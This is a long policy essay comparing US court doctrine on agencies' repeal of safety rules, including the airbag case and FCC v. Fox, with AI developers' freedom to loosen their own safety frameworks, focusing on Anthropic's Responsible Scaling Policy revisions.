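# Making AI developers explain weakened safety commitments: lessons from the law on rescinding agency rules

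## How agencies and AI developers change their own safety rules

Federal agencies in the United States write safety rules for things such as cars, drugs and power plants, under powers that Congress has given them, and they can later relax or repeal those rules. Companies that build advanced AI also write safety rules, but only for themselves. A developer publishes a policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will apply, and it can later rewrite that policy. An agency that weakens a rule generally has to give reasons, and a court can cancel the change if the reasons are poor. AI developers have far less of a duty to explain themselves when they weaken their policies. American courts have spent eighty years working out how agencies should have to explain their decisions, and those rulings are the obvious place to start for anyone drafting or judging a similar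 duty for AI developers.

### Agency rules and their repeal

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the default procedure. Congress passed it after the New Deal had greatly enlarged the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) describes it as the first attempt to standardize the work of all agencies. The APA covers nearly every executive body, including independent regulators, but not Congress, the courts or the President.

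The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* defines a rule broadly, as an agency statement with "future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. This includes everything from an emissions limit to an agency's interpretation of a statute. The important kind here is the legislative rule, which has the force of law. It binds both the companies it covers and the agency for as long as it remains in effect.

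A rescission is the formal repeal of a rule by the body that made it. The APA defines rule making as the process for "formulating, amending, or repealing a rule", so an agency that wants to repeal a rule must usually follow the same steps as for making one. It publishes a proposal, takes public comments and answers the significant ones, a process called notice and comment. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) describes the exceptions. An agency may skip the comment stage for "good cause", and rules without legal force do not require it. A new administration can also withdraw a rule that its predecessor finished but that the Federal Register, the government's official journal, has not yet printed. It can't do this once the rule is in print, and courts have generally refused to let agencies get the same result by suspending the rule's effective date, because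 a suspension amounts to an amendment.

A court can review an agency's decision once the agency has taken final action and somebody sues. The plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the agency's action caused and that a court order would probably fix. A general interest in good government is not enough. (This requirement would be awkward to apply to AI, where a safeguard may be meant to prevent a catastrophe that has not yet happened to anyone.) Section 706 of the Act then requires the court to "hold unlawful and set aside" agency action on any of several grounds, such as that the agency exceeded its powers or skipped a required procedure. The ground that matters most for a duty to explain covers action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Under this test, called arbitrary-and-capricious review, a judge asks whether the decision was reasonable and whether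 the agency explained it adequately, not whether the agency chose the best policy. The judge bases this on the record, which is the evidence and arguments the agency had before it when it decided.

Courts review an agency's repeal of a rule under the same standard as its adoption. An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for the new policy, address any earlier factual findings that conflict with it, and consider the people who relied on the old rule.

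If the agency fails the test, the usual remedy is vacatur, a court order that cancels the agency's action for everyone. When the cancelled action is a rescission, the old rule takes effect again. Sometimes a court instead leaves the agency's decision in force and sends it back for better reasons. Either way, the agency may try again. Vacatur is routine. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) recounts a remark by Chief Justice Roberts that judges on the federal appeals court in Washington order it very often.

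Courts' power to set aside an unlawful rule for everyone is in dispute. The Justice Department argues that a court may only disregard such a rule as between the parties who sued. The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which restricted nationwide injunctions, lends that argument some support but does not decide it. Relief limited to the parties seems hard to apply to the repeal of a safety rule, since a factory can hardly meet an emissions limit for one plaintiff alone. *CASA* allows relief that incidentally helps others when nothing narrower would give the plaintiff complete relief, and that exception may cover such cases.

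### Safety frameworks and who can amend them

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it will apply to them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these documents.

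AI developers' safety policies usually pair a capability with a response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, includes a threshold for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that cross it, the company says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous exchanges, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, and security measures.

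Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and sets out how to change it in three sentences. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose a change. The board approves it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. The company then publishes the new version by the day it takes effect, records the differences in a change log, and keeps the current version on its website.

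The clause does not require the company to give a reason or evidence for a change. It sets no minimum notice, so a change can take effect on the day the public first sees it. The Trust has a say but, as the clause is worded, no veto, and nobody outside the company has a say.

In practice Anthropic usually gives reasons anyway. Its log lists nine versions, five of them from February to July 2026, and some entries include arguments for the changes. In May 2025 the company removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that theft was not the most likely route to the harms in question. In July 2026 it stopped promising all regular-clearance staff a fully unredacted copy of each Risk Report, its periodic assessment of the dangers its models pose, and promised one to at least 200 employees instead. It cited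 the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Giving these explanations has some value because readers can dispute them.

But the company decides how much to explain. The entry for version 3.0, the largest change, is two sentences that describe it as a comprehensive rewrite and link to a post elsewhere. Anthropic's list of versions (2026) includes a redline, a marked-up comparison with the previous text, for four of the smaller revisions but not for 3.0. Anthropic has a decent excuse, since a redline of a complete rewrite would be close to unreadable, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, published a detailed defence of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on changes to the RSP since the previous report, although the RSP does not include such a section in its list of what a Risk Report must contain.

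One passage in the RSP comes close to a rule about reasons. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it could not achieve it. Anthropic thus treats failure to achieve a goal as a bad reason for loosening it. But the pledge covers only the Roadmap, and it is hard to break because it commits the company only to trying.

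### The promise to pause

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed the best-known pledge from its framework in version 3.0. The company had publicly pledged not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic damage until it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable, and many readers took that as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic announced the change and explained that pausing alone while careless rivals continued could leave the world less safe. It concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen" but judges it likely enough to prepare for. Under the company's own rules, no outsider could ask for the evidence behind that forecast, object before the new text took effect, or have the pledge restored if the reasons proved weak.

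People disagree about how much of a commitment this removed. A footnote in the previous version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitment had always been conditional in principle. They add that Anthropic gave the impression it was binding and did not correct this, and that some people now trust its other commitments less.

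Anthropic has since slowed down, although no commitment required it to. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which could be stolen) and to improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, presents such steps as voluntary, but he hopes to formalize them over time and calls for legislation (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). For now they are decisions rather than rules. Ending the pause would not change the text of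 the RSP, so even the three-sentence clause on changes would not apply.

### What a duty to explain is for

A ban on loosening safety promises would bind the developer to them, whereas a duty to explain lets it drop a promise if it says why and shows the basis for its reasons. Semafor quoted an Anthropic board member who contrasted the new, more flexible policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which is what a ban would do.

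There are good reasons to require an explanation for weakened commitments instead of banning them, because safety frameworks do need to change. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full rounds of model testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led teams to put frequency ahead of quality. At the same time, it disclosed that its latest round had been three days late and said the extra days had produced better tests. Anthropic may have been learning from experience, or it may have been relaxing a deadline it had just missed. A ban would block the change in either case. An explanation supported by evidence, such as a comparison of what the hurried and slower tests found, would help outsiders tell which it was.

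In Williams and Freund's view, Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and actually stopped, kept the promise but used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained openly. They prefer the last option because a promise that a company will not keep misleads its readers.

Whoever has to explain why a safeguard can be removed, and on what evidence, will find out before anyone outside does if the evidence is missing. Courts review an agency's decision on the evidence it had at the time, so the agency has to gather that evidence first. Writing also exposes weak reasons. "We were going to miss the deadline" may be accepted in a meeting but look much worse in a public document. The APA generally requires at least 30 days between publishing a final rule and putting it into effect, which is long enough for some hasty changes to be dropped, though it also delays good ones. Published reasons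 also give people specific claims to check and contest. A plaintiff can use them to challenge an agency in court, and a regulator, a customer or an employee might use them to challenge a developer.

A duty to explain changes does not guarantee good decisions. An organization can study the evidence carefully and still loosen a safeguard it should have kept, or it can decide for commercial reasons and publish more persuasive ones. By making commitments harder to loosen, the duty may also lead developers to write vaguer ones, so that there is less to loosen later. The old RSP created a similar incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it.

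### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone writing such a duty faces eight choices.

1. Content: whether a bare reason will do, or whether the developer must also publish its evidence and the alternatives it rejected.
2. Strength: whether a loosening needs better reasons than the original safeguard did. Courts hold agencies to the same standard in both directions, but a legislature could choose differently for AI.
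3. Reliance: how much weight to give people who arranged their affairs around the old promise. They exist. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice.
4. Binding promises: whether some commitments are so clear that no explanation should be enough to undo them.
5. Honesty: how to make sure that the stated reasons are the real ones, and that they date from the time of the decision.
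6. Consultation: whether outsiders may comment before the change takes effect.
7. Reviewer: who judges the explanation, and what happens if it fails. Anthropic commissions a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its main procedures.
8. Protection against avoidance: how to catch a loosening that does not look like one. In April 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI that automates AI research and called that month's changes mostly clarificatory. In July it revised the threshold again, settling that a model would not cross it if AI tools were greatly speeding up research while overall progress merely held steady. Whether that is a clarification or a loosening depends on what one took the earlier text to mean, and at present the company picks the label.

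## What an adequate explanation contains: the airbag case

A duty to explain must first specify what the explanation has to contain. American courts take their answer from a dispute over car safety. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) repealed a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in every new car, and State Farm, an insurance company, sued. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary and capricious, in an opinion by Justice Byron White. All nine justices agreed that the agency had ignored an obvious alternative, but they split five to four on whether it had said enough about seat belts.

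### The rule and its repeal

Standard 208 began in 1967 as a requirement to install seat belts, which most people then did not wear. The government turned to "passive restraints", which protect people who do nothing: either airbags or automatic belts, which attach to the door and close around the occupant. Over about 60 rulemaking notices, it imposed, amended, dropped and reimposed a passive restraint requirement. One interim version allowed an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the belts were connected. Drivers hated the interlock, and Congress banned interlock requirements in 1974.

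The 1977 version would have covered large cars from the 1982 model year and all cars by 1984. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic belts. NHTSA expected airbags in 60% of new cars and belts in the rest, and estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

By 1981 carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Owners would be able to detach most of these belts easily and leave them off for good. Car sales had slumped, and the new Reagan administration wanted to help the industry. In *Safety Sells*, a history of airbag regulation, Albaum (2005) recounts that David Stockman, soon to be the White House budget director, had marked the rule for quick repeal before Reagan took office. Albaum discloses having been an executive at an insurer that campaigned for airbags. Raymond Peck, the head of NHTSA, wrote the first draft of the decision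 himself while on vacation in Colorado. Several of his senior staff later said they had told him they disagreed.

In its published reasons, NHTSA said that people would detach the belts, and that reconnecting one takes the same deliberate act as buckling an ordinary belt. The agency therefore could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points. It would not impose a cost of about $1 billion for such a doubtful benefit, and it feared that people who paid for useless belts would turn against safety rules in general. But it repeated its earlier conclusion that airbag technology was sound, and did not argue that airbags had turned out badly.

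### Why a repeal is not like a decision never to regulate

The carmakers argued that courts should review a repeal as leniently as a refusal to make a rule. There is some sense in this, since if doubts about belts would have justified not adopting the rule in 1977, the same doubts could arguably justify dropping it in 1981.

White's narrow answer was that the vehicle safety statute provides for review of orders "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard, without distinguishing among them. His broad answer was that a repeal reverses a judgment the agency has already made. The agency once studied the problem and concluded that the rule would serve Congress's purposes, so it must explain why it no longer thinks so. An agency that never acted has no such conclusion to explain. An AI developer that drops a promised safeguard likewise has an earlier judgment to explain, unlike one that never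 promised it.

The Court did not want to freeze old rules in place. It accepted that circumstances change, but pointed out that they can call for a stricter rule as easily as for a repeal. It said that any presumption runs against changes the record does not justify, and not against regulation. It also allowed that a repeal may be easier to defend under the same test, since removing a rule may not carry the costs of a new one. The appeals court had demanded "increasingly clear and convincing reasons" because Congress had seemed to favor passive restraints, and the justices unanimously rejected that stricter test. (The Court returned to how good the reasons for a change must be in *FCC v. Fox* in 2009.)

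### The four marks of an arbitrary decision

White listed four signs that a decision is arbitrary. The facts of the case are relevant to each, though the opinion does not discuss them in order.

An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Cost was a proper factor here because the statute requires standards to be reasonable and practicable, though the Court reminded NHTSA that Congress had put safety first. The agency came closest to relying on a wrong factor when it treated the carmakers' plans as decisive. For nearly a decade, White wrote, the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". NHTSA could not revoke a standard that existing technology could meet simply because the industry had chosen an ineffective seatbelt. Courts can apply this test only where a statute indicates which factors count. A duty on AI developers would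 also have to indicate which reasons are permissible, for example whether a developer may cite a competitor's plans.

An agency also acts arbitrarily if it entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem. This decided the case, because NHTSA's statement did not contain a single sentence about requiring airbags alone. The rule's aim was automatic protection, and NHTSA had added belts only because it believed they would work as well as airbags. If detachable belts did not work, that justified at most an amendment to exclude them, and the obvious response was to require airbags.

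The third sign is an explanation that runs counter to the evidence. NHTSA had data from cars already on the road showing that 84% of people with automatic belts in Volkswagen Rabbits used them, against 34% with manual belts. In 1978 and 1979 Chevettes, the figures were 72% against 34%. NHTSA discounted these numbers because the buyers were unusual and an interlock had discouraged them from detaching the belts. Use was still 70% in 1980 Chevettes, from which General Motors had removed the interlock. But the Court left it to the agency to decide how far the studies applied to other drivers.

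The Court was more critical of NHTSA's reasoning about nondetachable belts, which let out slack so that the occupant can climb free. NHTSA had treated them like the ignition interlock and predicted the same public anger. But the belts do not stop a car from starting, and the Court agreed with the appeals court that everything in the record suggested a different reaction. In 1978, NHTSA had said that it did not expect such belts to cause serious problems in getting out.

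The last sign is an explanation so implausible that neither a difference of view nor agency expertise could account for it. The Supreme Court did not call the agency's explanation that implausible, though Judge Harry Edwards of the appeals court nearly had, describing the repeal as "a determined effort to achieve a particular result" regardless of the facts. Pointing to an alternative the agency had left out helped State Farm much more than calling the conclusion absurd would have.

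### The unanimous holding on airbags

All nine justices held that NHTSA could not abandon the rule without considering an airbags-only requirement. Airbags were already one of the two technologies that the rule allowed, and NHTSA had itself found them effective. The holding does not require an agency to discuss every conceivable alternative. A drafter can borrow that limit by requiring a developer to discuss the safeguards already in its own policy, but not every conceivable one.

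In court, the lawyers defending the repeal offered reasons against requiring airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars and likely public hostility. The justices refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them when it repealed the rule.

According to Albaum, Peck thought the statute did not let him require a particular device, because it called for performance standards. He told Congress that his staff had argued for keeping the rule because there would be no airbags without it, but that he could get airbags into cars without the rule. So people inside NHTSA had argued about the central question, and the public explanation left it out. A duty to publish the alternatives would have forced Peck to defend his reliance on voluntary adoption in writing.

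### The divided holding on belts

The five-justice majority accepted that an agency may repeal a rule because it seriously doubts the rule will work, even without direct evidence of failure. But an agency that cites "substantial uncertainty" must also explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more.

NHTSA had treated a detached automatic belt as no better than a manual one. White pointed out that an automatic belt, once reconnected, keeps working until somebody detaches it again. Many people who did not wear belts told surveyors that they forgot or found them a bother, and with an automatic belt the same inertia would keep them protected. The 20% to 50% of motorists who already wore belts some of the time might become regular users. Belt use had to rise by about 13 percentage points to justify the rule's cost. White said the agency had to deal with this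 argument, though he did not claim that use would rise that far.

Justice William Rehnquist, joined by three other justices, thought NHTSA's explanation, though "by no means a model", was adequate because it connected the facts to the decision. The agency had expected a small increase in belt use and judged that it was not worth the money. Rehnquist also thought the agency had good grounds for doubting studies of people who had chosen to buy cars with these belts.

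Rehnquist then observed that the change seemed related to the election of a president from another party, which was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising costs and benefits. This is a serious argument, because no study of belt use can settle how much to spend on an uncertain gain in safety, or how much public irritation to risk. Officials have to make those judgments, and the voters had just replaced the officials who made them in 1977. If courts require new facts before a policy can change, the first administration to regulate can impose its own attitude to risk on its successors. An official who looks at the same evidence and honestly thinks $1 billion is too much should be able to say so and act on it.

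But NHTSA had attributed the repeal to the carmakers' plans and never cited a new administration's priorities. Rehnquist also wrote that a new administration must stay within the statute, and he joined the holding on airbags. In his view, officials may weigh the considerations differently after an election, but they must still explain why they rejected an option the rule already contained. The argument applies only partly to AI developers, who may also come to weigh the same risks differently but have no mandate from voters to do so.

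### What happened next

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering airbags or reinstating the rule. Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw the review of regulations at the White House, thought the ruling allowed a second repeal with better reasons, but Elizabeth Dole, the new Secretary of Transportation, wanted cars to have airbags.

The result was NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984). It phased in automatic restraints and required them in all new cars from September 1989, unless states with two-thirds of the population passed laws requiring seat belt use. In the rule, Dole acknowledged that *State Farm* prevented an outright repeal "at this time".

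Dole also considered requiring airbags alone, and decided against it. The Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, filed in 1987, gives the reasons. Airbags would add $320 to the price of a car by the government's estimate and $800 by the carmakers'. Some people feared the chemicals inside airbags or accidental inflation. There were also doubts about using airbags in small cars and with small children, and a mandate might hold back better inventions. New York State challenged the decision, and the appeals court upheld it in 1986. NHTSA had acted unlawfully in 1981 by ignoring the airbag-only option, but it could lawfully reject that option in 1984 because it was required only to consider alternatives, not to adopt them.

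Because of the condition about state laws, carmakers lobbied for seat-belt laws that would trigger the repeal, while insurers and safety groups lobbied for ones that would not quite meet the federal criteria. New Jersey capped its fine at $20, below the $25 minimum in the criteria, and California wrote its law to cancel itself if the federal government counted it toward the repeal. By 1987 belt laws covered about 70% of the population, but too few of these laws met the criteria, so the requirement stayed when the deadline passed in April 1989. Belt use had meanwhile risen from the 12.5% that NHTSA assumed in 1984 to 42% in a 1987 survey of 19 cities.

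Carmakers could still comply with detachable belts, and at first most planned to. They later switched to airbags, partly because of extra regulatory credit for cars that had them, competition between Ford and Chrysler, and news stories about drivers who walked away from crashes. In 1991 Congress passed the Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act, which required airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. By 1995 almost all new cars already had them.

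### How much credit the case deserves

NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags have saved more than 50,000 lives. That is far fewer per year than the 12,000 forecast for passive restraints in 1977, partly because many more people now wear seat belts, and an airbag adds less protection for someone already wearing one.

This was partly due to *State Farm*. Dole conceded in her rule that the judgment was an obstacle to repeal, and Albaum calls that rule the most influential decision in the history of airbag regulation. But some carmakers were moving toward airbags anyway. Mercedes-Benz announced airbags for its American cars in January 1983, five months before the judgment, and Ford was working with Peck on a fleet of airbag-equipped cars for the government. Airbags later spread through Europe without a mandate. Albaum attributes this to good experience with them in the United States, so Europe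 is a poor guide to what Americans would have bought without the rule.

Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, tried to separate the effects of federal standards from those of manufacturers' voluntary actions, and attributed 63% of the net benefits to the standards. The figure covers all vehicle safety standards from 1968 to 2019, so it can't be applied directly to airbags, but it is a reason not to credit regulation, let alone one lawsuit, with every life saved.

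The case most likely preserved a legal requirement that the industry and much of the White House wanted gone, and so brought airbags into ordinary cars some years sooner. It did not make up for the time already lost. The 1977 rule would have covered all cars by the 1984 model year, but the requirement did not reach them all until 1990. Carmakers had started dismantling their programs within hours of the repeal. An immediate airbag mandate would also have caused some harm, since early airbags injured or killed some people, especially women and children, and engineers had to redesign them. NHTSA would have had real difficulties to discuss in 1981 if it had considered such a mandate.

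### A checklist for drafters

An explanation for loosening a safeguard should cover four things, which a later section applies to AI safety frameworks.

1. **What changed.** Identify the fact, forecast or priority that is different now. If the evidence is the same and the decision-maker simply weighs it differently, the explanation should admit that.
2. **What the evidence is.** Include the findings that point the other way, and what nobody yet knows. If the evidence is thin, explain why the change can't wait for more. In one survey that NHTSA had in hand, 38% of people said they would welcome automatic belts and another 25% would tolerate them. Its explanation of the repeal did not discuss these answers.
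3. **Which alternatives were available.** Cover at least the other safeguards in the existing policy, a narrower amendment that removes only the part that failed, and a temporary suspension. The Court said that NHTSA could have suspended the rule while it studied an airbag requirement.
4. **Why the old reasons no longer hold.** Go back to the findings that justified the safeguard and either rebut each one or explain why it now matters less. NHTSA could not have rebutted its 1977 finding that airbags worked, because it still believed it.

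## Whether loosening a rule needs stronger reasons than adopting it

American courts do not require an agency to give stronger reasons for loosening a rule than for adopting it. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to review changes of policy more strictly than new policies. Congress has made loosening harder in a few fields, and legislators could do the same for AI developers. The case for doing so depends mostly on what is at stake and who is asking for the change.

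### Swearing on television

Federal law bans indecent language on broadcast radio and television, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the ban between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. In 1978 the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's finding that a daytime radio broadcast of George Carlin's "Filthy Words", a 12-minute comedy monologue full of expletives, was indecent. For years afterwards the FCC did not act against broadcasters over a single passing expletive that didn't literally describe sex or excretion. After the singer Bono swore on NBC's broadcast of the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC declared in 2004 that even a single expletive could be indecent. It later applied the new policy, without imposing fines, to remarks by Cher and Nicole Richie at awards shows that Fox had aired in 2002 and 2003.

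The FCC reasoned that these words offend because of their sexual or excretory meaning, even when the speaker doesn't mean them literally. It also expected that allowing single expletives would lead to more of them, and noted that bleeping had become easier. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, found this explanation inadequate. Its precedents required an agency to explain why its original reasons were no longer decisive and why the new rule carried out the statute at least as well as the old one.

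The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Antonin Scalia found no basis in the Administrative Procedure Act for reviewing changes more strictly. He wrote that *State Farm*, the airbag case, had required more explanation for a repeal than for a failure to act, but not more than for a new rule. An agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change, stay within the statute, give good reasons for the new policy, and believe that the new policy is an improvement. It need not convince a court that the new reasons are better than the old ones. Courts now call this the change-in-position doctrine.

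Scalia thought an agency need not separately prove that it believes its new policy is better, because deliberately changing course is enough to show that. This inference is weaker for a company, which may deliberately adopt a policy because it is cheaper. Anyone adapting the test for AI developers should make them explain whom the new policy is better for.

The FCC was tightening its policy, so the Second Circuit's stricter test for policy changes had protected the earlier, more lenient policy. A high bar for every change entrenches existing rules, and in a field where those rules are weak, it would mostly entrench weak rules. Someone who wants to protect AI safeguards therefore needs an argument specific to loosening rules and can't rely on the general value of consistency.

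Scalia also rejected the Second Circuit's demand for evidence that a single expletive harms children, because nobody could run a study that deliberately exposed some children to swearing for years and shielded others. He contrasted this with the airbag case, where the agency could readily have obtained data. A drafter could apply the same distinction to AI. A developer can't run an experiment on whether its rivals would have joined a pause, but it can measure how often a filter blocks legitimate users or how often testers get past it, and should have to publish the results if it wants to remove the filter.

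### When an agency has to say more

Scalia recognized that a fuller explanation is needed when the new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. Such reliance raises separate questions about what those people are owed. In his view, the change itself is not suspect in either case, but ignoring the earlier findings or the people who relied on the old policy would be arbitrary.

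Agencies have lost in court after contradicting their own findings without adequate explanation. In 2011 the US Fish and Wildlife Service found that the Pacific walrus warranted listing as a threatened or endangered species, but in 2017 it reversed that finding. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Service had not sufficiently explained the reversal, according to the court's summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (2021). The same court set aside a 2003 exemption that freed the Tongass National Forest in Alaska from a federal rule against building roads. The judges decided that the Agriculture Department had not adequately explained a "dramatically changed finding", according to LexBlog. Both decisions loosened protections, but the standard the court applied makes no special provision for loosening.

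An agency can reverse a policy more easily if it disagrees with its predecessors about values than about facts. Appellate courts have let agencies reverse themselves on an unchanged record when the agencies gave more weight to one goal than to another. But many findings mix fact and judgment. "The risk is acceptable" depends on an estimate of the risk and on a view about how much risk to accept, and an agency has an incentive to present the whole finding as a matter of values. In *No Road to Change*, Sturges (2020) counts uncertainty about how far courts should defer to agencies among the weaknesses of the *Fox* standard.

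Justice Anthony Kennedy, who cast the fifth vote in *Fox*, wrote separately to stress the ruling's limits. He doubted that one answer could cover every change, since an agency may have learned a great deal since it made the old rule or may still be guessing. But he insisted that an agency could not disregard its own inconvenient findings. In his view, NHTSA had done that when it repealed the airbag rule, but the FCC had not, because it had based its old policy on its reading of the Carlin decision and not on facts about broadcasting.

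Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought that good reasons for a new policy often fail to answer the question "Why did you change?" He imagined an official who flips a coin to decide which side of the road people should drive on. That might be a rational way to choose at first, but it would be a ridiculous reason to switch sides 25 years later. Breyer denied that he wanted a stricter standard, and he accepted that sometimes an agency can only say that it now weighs the same considerations differently. He objected that the FCC had justified its old leniency by the need to respect the First Amendment, and had then said "next to nothing" about how the new policy fitted with that need. Scalia replied that the FCC had spent four pages on the subject.

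The justices disagreed less than the vote suggests. Kennedy agreed with Breyer that an agency reversing an earlier determination must explain why it now rejects the considerations that led to it, so five justices endorsed at least that requirement. A drafter can reasonably ask the same of AI developers whenever they weaken a safeguard, since a company that gave reasons for the safeguard can easily look them up.

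The exception for contradicted findings, however, favors developers that don't publish the evidence for their safeguards. A developer that published test results when it adopted a safeguard would have to address them before weakening it, while one that had only made a promise could drop it with less explanation. To avoid this, a duty to explain would also have to require developers to record their findings when they adopt a safeguard.

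### What counts as a change

An agency has to explain a change only if it has made one, and the Supreme Court took a narrow view of what counts as a change in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). The FDA had told manufacturers in guidance that it did not require any specific studies. It then refused to let two companies sell flavored liquids for e-cigarettes because their applications lacked a randomized trial, a study following users over time, or other robust evidence that dessert, candy and fruit flavors had benefits over tobacco flavor. The Regulatory Review's *Nothing to See Here, Move Along* (2025) quotes the companies' complaint of a "surprise switcheroo".

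Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, divided the doctrine into two questions: whether the agency changed an existing policy, and if so, whether it acknowledged the change and gave good reasons. He conceded that the companies may have expected a lower standard of proof, but held that the FDA had never committed to one and that the comparison with tobacco flavor was a "predictable outgrowth" of its earlier statements. The FDA had also called the companies' marketing plans "critical" but declined to read them in order to save effort. It did not contest in the Supreme Court that this was an error, and the justices sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the error had mattered.

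If legislators copied this test for AI, developers could easily loosen a vague safety framework without explaining why, because almost any later reading could pass as an outgrowth of the original. Legislators could instead require an explanation whenever the new text or interpretation permits something that a reasonable reader would have thought the old one prohibited.

Alito also left open whether the doctrine applies when an agency departs from guidance that was never binding. He assumed that it does because both sides had. Safety frameworks resemble guidance more than binding regulations, so a duty on developers should cover them expressly. Scalia had written in *Fox* that an agency "need not always" give a more detailed justification for a change than for a new policy, but Alito's paraphrase omits "always". His next sentence keeps the exception for reliance, but the passage does not mention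 the exception for contradicted findings. These omissions should not be read as abolishing that exception, though an agency's lawyers will probably argue that they did.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has since rejected two claims that agencies changed position without explaining why. In February 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026) decided *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, which concerned an agreement by the tax authorities to give immigration officials the addresses of some taxpayers. The challengers argued that the tax authorities had not explained why they changed their interpretation of a statute. The judges found the statute clear, and held that once a court has settled what a law means, an agency's reasons for changing its reading no longer matter. In June the D.C. Circuit (2026) rejected an insurer's claim that Medicare officials had failed to explain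 a change in how they calculated its star rating.

Reed Shaw, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* that the February ruling is narrow. He says agencies must still explain changes in policies that Congress left to their discretion, consider whether people relied on the old policy, and address their earlier findings. That seems right. The ruling is also a poor model for safety frameworks, because no court settles what a developer's voluntary policy means. The developer interprets the policy itself and can loosen a safeguard as effectively by reinterpreting the text as by changing it.

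### Statutes that restrict loosening

Congress has sometimes barred agencies from loosening a standard. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act, for example, has an "anti-backsliding" clause that prevents the Department of Energy from lowering its efficiency standards for certain home appliances.

In January 2001 the department published a standard for central air conditioners that the Clinton administration had developed. It raised the required seasonal energy efficiency ratio (cooling per unit of electricity used) from about 10 to 13, according to ENR's *Federal Court Overturns DOE Air-Conditioner Standard*. Before that standard took effect, the Bush administration replaced it with one of 12. This cut the improvement over the old standard from 30% to 20%, by the figures in BuildingGreen's *Court Rules for Air Conditioner Efficiency*.

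The department argued that it could decide when the clause began to apply, and could therefore weaken a standard that was not yet in force. But in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit held that the clause applied as soon as the department published the standard in the Federal Register. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NRDC v. Abraham* adds that the court also thought the department could not have used the Administrative Procedure Act to remove the standard. The department noted in the Federal Register (2004) that the court said it did not intend to affect any challenge to the standard itself.

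The Clean Air Act gives regulators more room. If the Environmental Protection Agency relaxes a national air quality standard, places that had not yet met the old standard must keep controls at least as strict as before. Another clause lets regulators change older controls in places with dirty air only if the replacement cuts pollution by at least as much.

It can be hard to tell from the limit alone whether a change in air quality rules loosens them. The agency replaced a limit on ozone averaged over one hour with a limit averaged over eight, which was stricter overall. But the D.C. Circuit (2009) explained in a later case that some areas faced only a more flexible set of requirements under the new standard.

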